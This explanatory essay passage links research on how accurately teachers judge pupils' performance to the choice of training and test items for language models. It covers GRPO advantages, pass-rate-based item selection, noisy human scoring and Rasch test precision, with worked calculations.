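If matching matters, pupils should learn more from teachers who predict their performance well. Karing and colleagues checked this by retesting the reading of 502 pupils a year later, at the end of sixth grade. They allowed for each pupil's earlier reading, general cognitive ability, gender, family status and type of school. Pupils' later reading was 0.15 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase (about 11 percentage points) in their teacher's hit rate. Rank-order accuracy made no difference (−0.02).

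The hit rate might matter more because getting the order right doesn't ensure that anyone gets suitable work, as the invented teacher above shows. But the evidence is thin. The effect has a standard error of 0.09, so it would fall just short of significance on a conventional two-sided test. A high hit rate may also partly reflect a strong class. Consistent with this, the estimated advantage of attending a Gymnasium fell from 0.37 to 0.19 when the researchers added the hit rate to their analysis. Among Gymnasium classes alone, the effect of the hit rate was 0.17, significant only at the 10% level.

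The researchers then split the classes by how the teachers described their lessons:

| Classes | Effect of hit rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Less individualized lessons | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| More individualized lessons | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Few structural cues | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Many structural cues | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The difference between 0.10 and 0.23 is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance, though it makes sense that accuracy would help more in individualized lessons. A teacher who gives everyone the same task has little use for knowing what each pupil can do. The difference for structural cues, such as summarizing the lesson so that pupils remember the main point, is about three times its standard error.

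That result was unexpected, and it contradicts an earlier finding by Helmke and Schrader (1987), who studied fifth-grade mathematics in lower-track schools. As Karing and colleagues describe it, teachers' rank-order accuracy had no overall relation to their pupils' progress, but pupils gained most when an accurate teacher also gave many structural cues or much individual support. Karing and colleagues suggest that the pupils in their own study, most of them at a Gymnasium, could organise their learning without such cues. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

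Results in mathematics are mixed too. The 2024 overview by Karing and colleagues reports no relation between the hit rates of 29 mathematics teachers and their pupils' progress. But Anders and colleagues (2010) found that pupils made more progress between ninth and tenth grade if their mathematics teachers were better at ranking them, or at judging how many of them would solve a task. Teachers who judged the tasks well also gave more intellectually challenging lessons, which seemed to account for their pupils' extra progress. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that good predictions help by improving the choice of tasks.

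The most recent of these studies, *Does teacher judgment accuracy matter?* (Kolovou, Hochweber and Praetorius, 2024), calls the evidence "inconclusive". It followed 646 pupils of 35 language teachers for three years. It measured teachers' accuracy for whole classes and for individual pupils, and the measure for individual pupils predicted achievement. The study found no sign that better teaching explained the link, so it is unclear how accuracy would have helped, and the correlation can't show that it did. An experiment could settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teachers better information about which tasks each pupil can do.

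Studies of differentiation (giving pupils different work according to their abilities) are slightly more encouraging. In *Effective Differentiation Practices*, Deunk, Smale-Jacobse and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in primary schools. Using computer systems to differentiate had small to moderate benefits, as did differentiation within a broader programme. Simply grouping pupils by ability had a small negative effect on the weaker pupils and no effect on the others.

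### Why a model learns little from items it always solves

For an AI model, the link between difficulty and learning is easier to calculate. Developers often train language models on items that software can score, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one common version, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each item, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on

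advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

The model therefore learns only from items with mixed results. If its chance of success on an item is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of mixed results in eight attempts is

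1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Success rate | Chance of mixed results | Attempts needed, on average, for one mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 80% or 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 95% or 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 99% or 1% | 8% | 104 |

A developer who mistakes an item the model solves 99% of the time for one it solves 50% of the time will waste most of the attempts on it. Mistaking an 80% item for a 50% one does little harm. Choosing training items therefore requires telling items the model nearly always solves from those it sometimes fails, but it doesn't require precise predictions.

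The success rate for a whole set of items can't show this. A model that gets 80% of a set right might have an 80% chance on every item, in which case 83% of the groups would be mixed. Or it might always solve four fifths of the items and never solve the rest, in which case no groups would be mixed. Human difficulty has the same limitation. Even if it correctly identifies a set of tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, the model may always solve half of those tasks and never solve the others.

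### Selecting items by measured pass rate

Developers can avoid predicting which items a model will get right by having it try each one several times and measuring its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes using pass rates to train a model that repairs software. Training began with 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 training steps, the developers added 500 problems that the current model had failed in all 16 attempts. Some of these would have been solvable with more attempts, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

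Several methods from 2026 favor items of intermediate difficulty. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) chooses the items whose estimated success rate is closest to 50%, using estimates that training produces anyway. *Learning from Failures* (2026) prioritizes replaying items with moderate pass rates and falls back on the full set when there are too few.

*DARE* (2026) keeps items of every difficulty but samples the easiest and hardest less often, partly so that the model doesn't forget easy skills. It bases the sampling on the variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the success rate *p* is 50%. At one setting, an item's chance of selection is proportional to this variance, so the model would see an item with a 95% success rate about a fifth as often as one with a 50% rate, and an item with a 99% rate about one twenty-fifth as often.

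*Beyond Variance* (2026) trains on just two items, an easy one and a hard one, rather than on items of medium difficulty. The items are chosen before training starts, by measured success rate. Giving the model the beginning of a solution can also make a hard item easier. If this raised the model's chance of success from 1% to 20%, the chance of mixed results would rise from 8% to 83%.

Measured pass rates go out of date as the model learns. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selects items by their past results and then checks them against the current model. Most items that passed the first stage but failed the second had become too easy. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a second model to read each question and predict how much the first model will learn from it. The predictor's target is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the first model's pass rate on its latest attempts. The developers keep retraining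 the predictor on recent results, which gives it constant feedback that most overseers don't get.

A pass rate from a few attempts is also imprecise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliably developers can identify the items that a model solves at most 10% of the time, using 1,023 mathematics problems and a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With eight attempts, an item counts as hard only if the model fails every time. An item with a 20% success rate is wrongly counted as hard 17% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate is missed 34% of the time.

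To measure the effect, Chakma and colleagues compared the lists of hard items from two rounds of attempts by the same model. They counted the items on both lists as a share of those on either:

| Attempts per item | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 40 | about 80% |
| 128 | 88% |
| 242 | 90% |

These errors matter for claims about what a model can't learn. Chen and colleagues (2026) called a group of hard items "unlearnable" because the model sometimes solved them but barely improved with training. Chakma and colleagues later found that the model improved on them at roughly a third of the rate for "learnable" items. Which items were in the group also depended heavily on how the researchers combined results from five training runs. The published rule selected 74 items, and a slightly different one selected 228. The published rule also excluded 218 items on which the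 model had earned no reward in at least one run, but the model later solved 116 of these at least once in 128 attempts.

The same study shows that mixed results don't guarantee learning. Of 156 slow items, 35 gave the model at least as many useful training steps as the average learnable item, yet the model still improved slowly on them. The reason is unknown. The successful attempts may have contained poor reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, but Chakma and colleagues could not test this.

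For training, errors in selection may matter less than the formula suggests. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two selection rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The models scored within one percentage point of each other on new problems, though the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size. Selection errors near the threshold should do almost no harm. With a 10% threshold, for example, an item just below it with a 9% success rate gives mixed results 53% of the time, and an item just above it with an 11% success rate does so 61% of the time.

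### Human judgment or a trial run

All these methods define difficulty by the model's own failures, not by how hard people find the item. An invented example shows what a developer could gain from measuring instead of guessing. Suppose that a pool of 1,000 items contains 600 that the model solves 99% of the time, 200 that it solves half the time, and 200 that it solves 1% of the time. The developer wants 100 of them for training:

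| Method of selection | 50% items among the 100 | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 26 |
| By an overseer whose choices are right 35% of the time | 35 | 40 |
| Items with mixed results in a trial of eight attempts | 76 | 77 |

The overseer does better than chance but much worse than a single trial of each item. An overseer who relied on how hard items are for humans might not even reach 35%, since human difficulty was almost no help in finding the school mathematics questions that ChatGPT 3.5 failed.

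The trial takes 8,000 attempts, which requires little compute for short mathematics problems but a lot if each attempt is a programming task that runs for hours. Human predictions are more useful for such long tasks, at least for excluding those that are obviously too easy. Earlier models' results would probably be an even better guide, since different AI models tend to fail on the same programming problems.

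### When nobody can score the hard items

A developer can't measure a pass rate without knowing which answers are right. If people rather than software score the answers, their mistakes can make useless items look ideal. Suppose a model never solves an item, but a reviewer accepts 40% of its wrong answers, more or less at random. The item then appears to have a pass rate of 40%, and eight attempts will include both accepted and rejected answers 98% of the time. A developer who selects items by pass rate would choose this one, and every reward would go to a wrong answer.

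Rejecting right answers also does harm. If the model always solves an item and the reviewer rejects 5% of its answers, 34% of the groups will have mixed results, and all of those will teach the model to avoid some of its right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions, so accepting wrong answers is probably the more serious problem for items near the limit of what people can judge.

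Some items are hard to solve but easy to score. Anyone can check an anagram, and software can check a formal proof or run tests on a program. When hard items are also hard to score, developers can train the model on easier items that people score reliably and hope it improves on the harder ones too.

A capable model may already solve the easier items every time, and would then learn nothing from them. But some tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI models. People can score a model's attempts at these tasks accurately, so the model can learn from them. Overseers are not good at predicting where these failures will occur, but they can find them by scoring the model's answers to many easy items.

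Whether the improvement carries over to harder items depends partly on what this kind of training does, which Chakma and colleagues describe as disputed. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that it may mainly sharpen the model's existing abilities, while Liu and colleagues (2026) report that longer training extends what the model can solve. If Yue and colleagues are right, training on easier items might make a model more reliable without helping it solve problems it couldn't solve before. The staged training in *Kimi-Dev* doesn't settle the question, because the model also earned rewards on the harder problems once the developers added them.

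If experts can score a few hard items, even at great expense, developers can test whether training on easier items improves results on harder ones. They would keep the hard items out of training, train the model on easier ones, and compare its results on the hard items before and after. With 100 hard items, an improvement from 40% to 55% would be about twice its standard error of 7 points. The test covers only items that experts can still score, and the model may do worse on items that nobody can score.

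### Tests of a model's limits

Tests of what a model can do need items of suitable difficulty for a similar reason. In the Rasch model, if a test has *n* items and the model has a chance *p* of solving each, the standard error of its estimated ability is

1 / √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is the same variance that *DARE* uses to choose training items. With 100 items that the model solves half the time, the standard error is 0.2 units of ability. The same precision would take about 530 items that the model solves 95% of the time, or about 2,500 that it solves 99% of the time.

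Items that are too hard are equally uninformative. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, for example, four systems solved none of the 68 problems, but by the rule of three their true success rates could be about 4%. The test therefore can't establish that GPT-6 Astra, which solved 3%, is better than the rest.

Test writers can guard against bad predictions by including items of widely varying difficulty, so that some are likely to be informative for any model. They can also give the model a harder item after each success and an easier one after each failure. Both methods work best if the writers rank items by how often other AI models fail them, because the ranking for people may be different.

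A single failure doesn't show that an item is beyond a model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 items. It will fail about 100 of them, and a developer might collect these as examples of what it can't do. On a second attempt, the model would solve about 90 of the 100.
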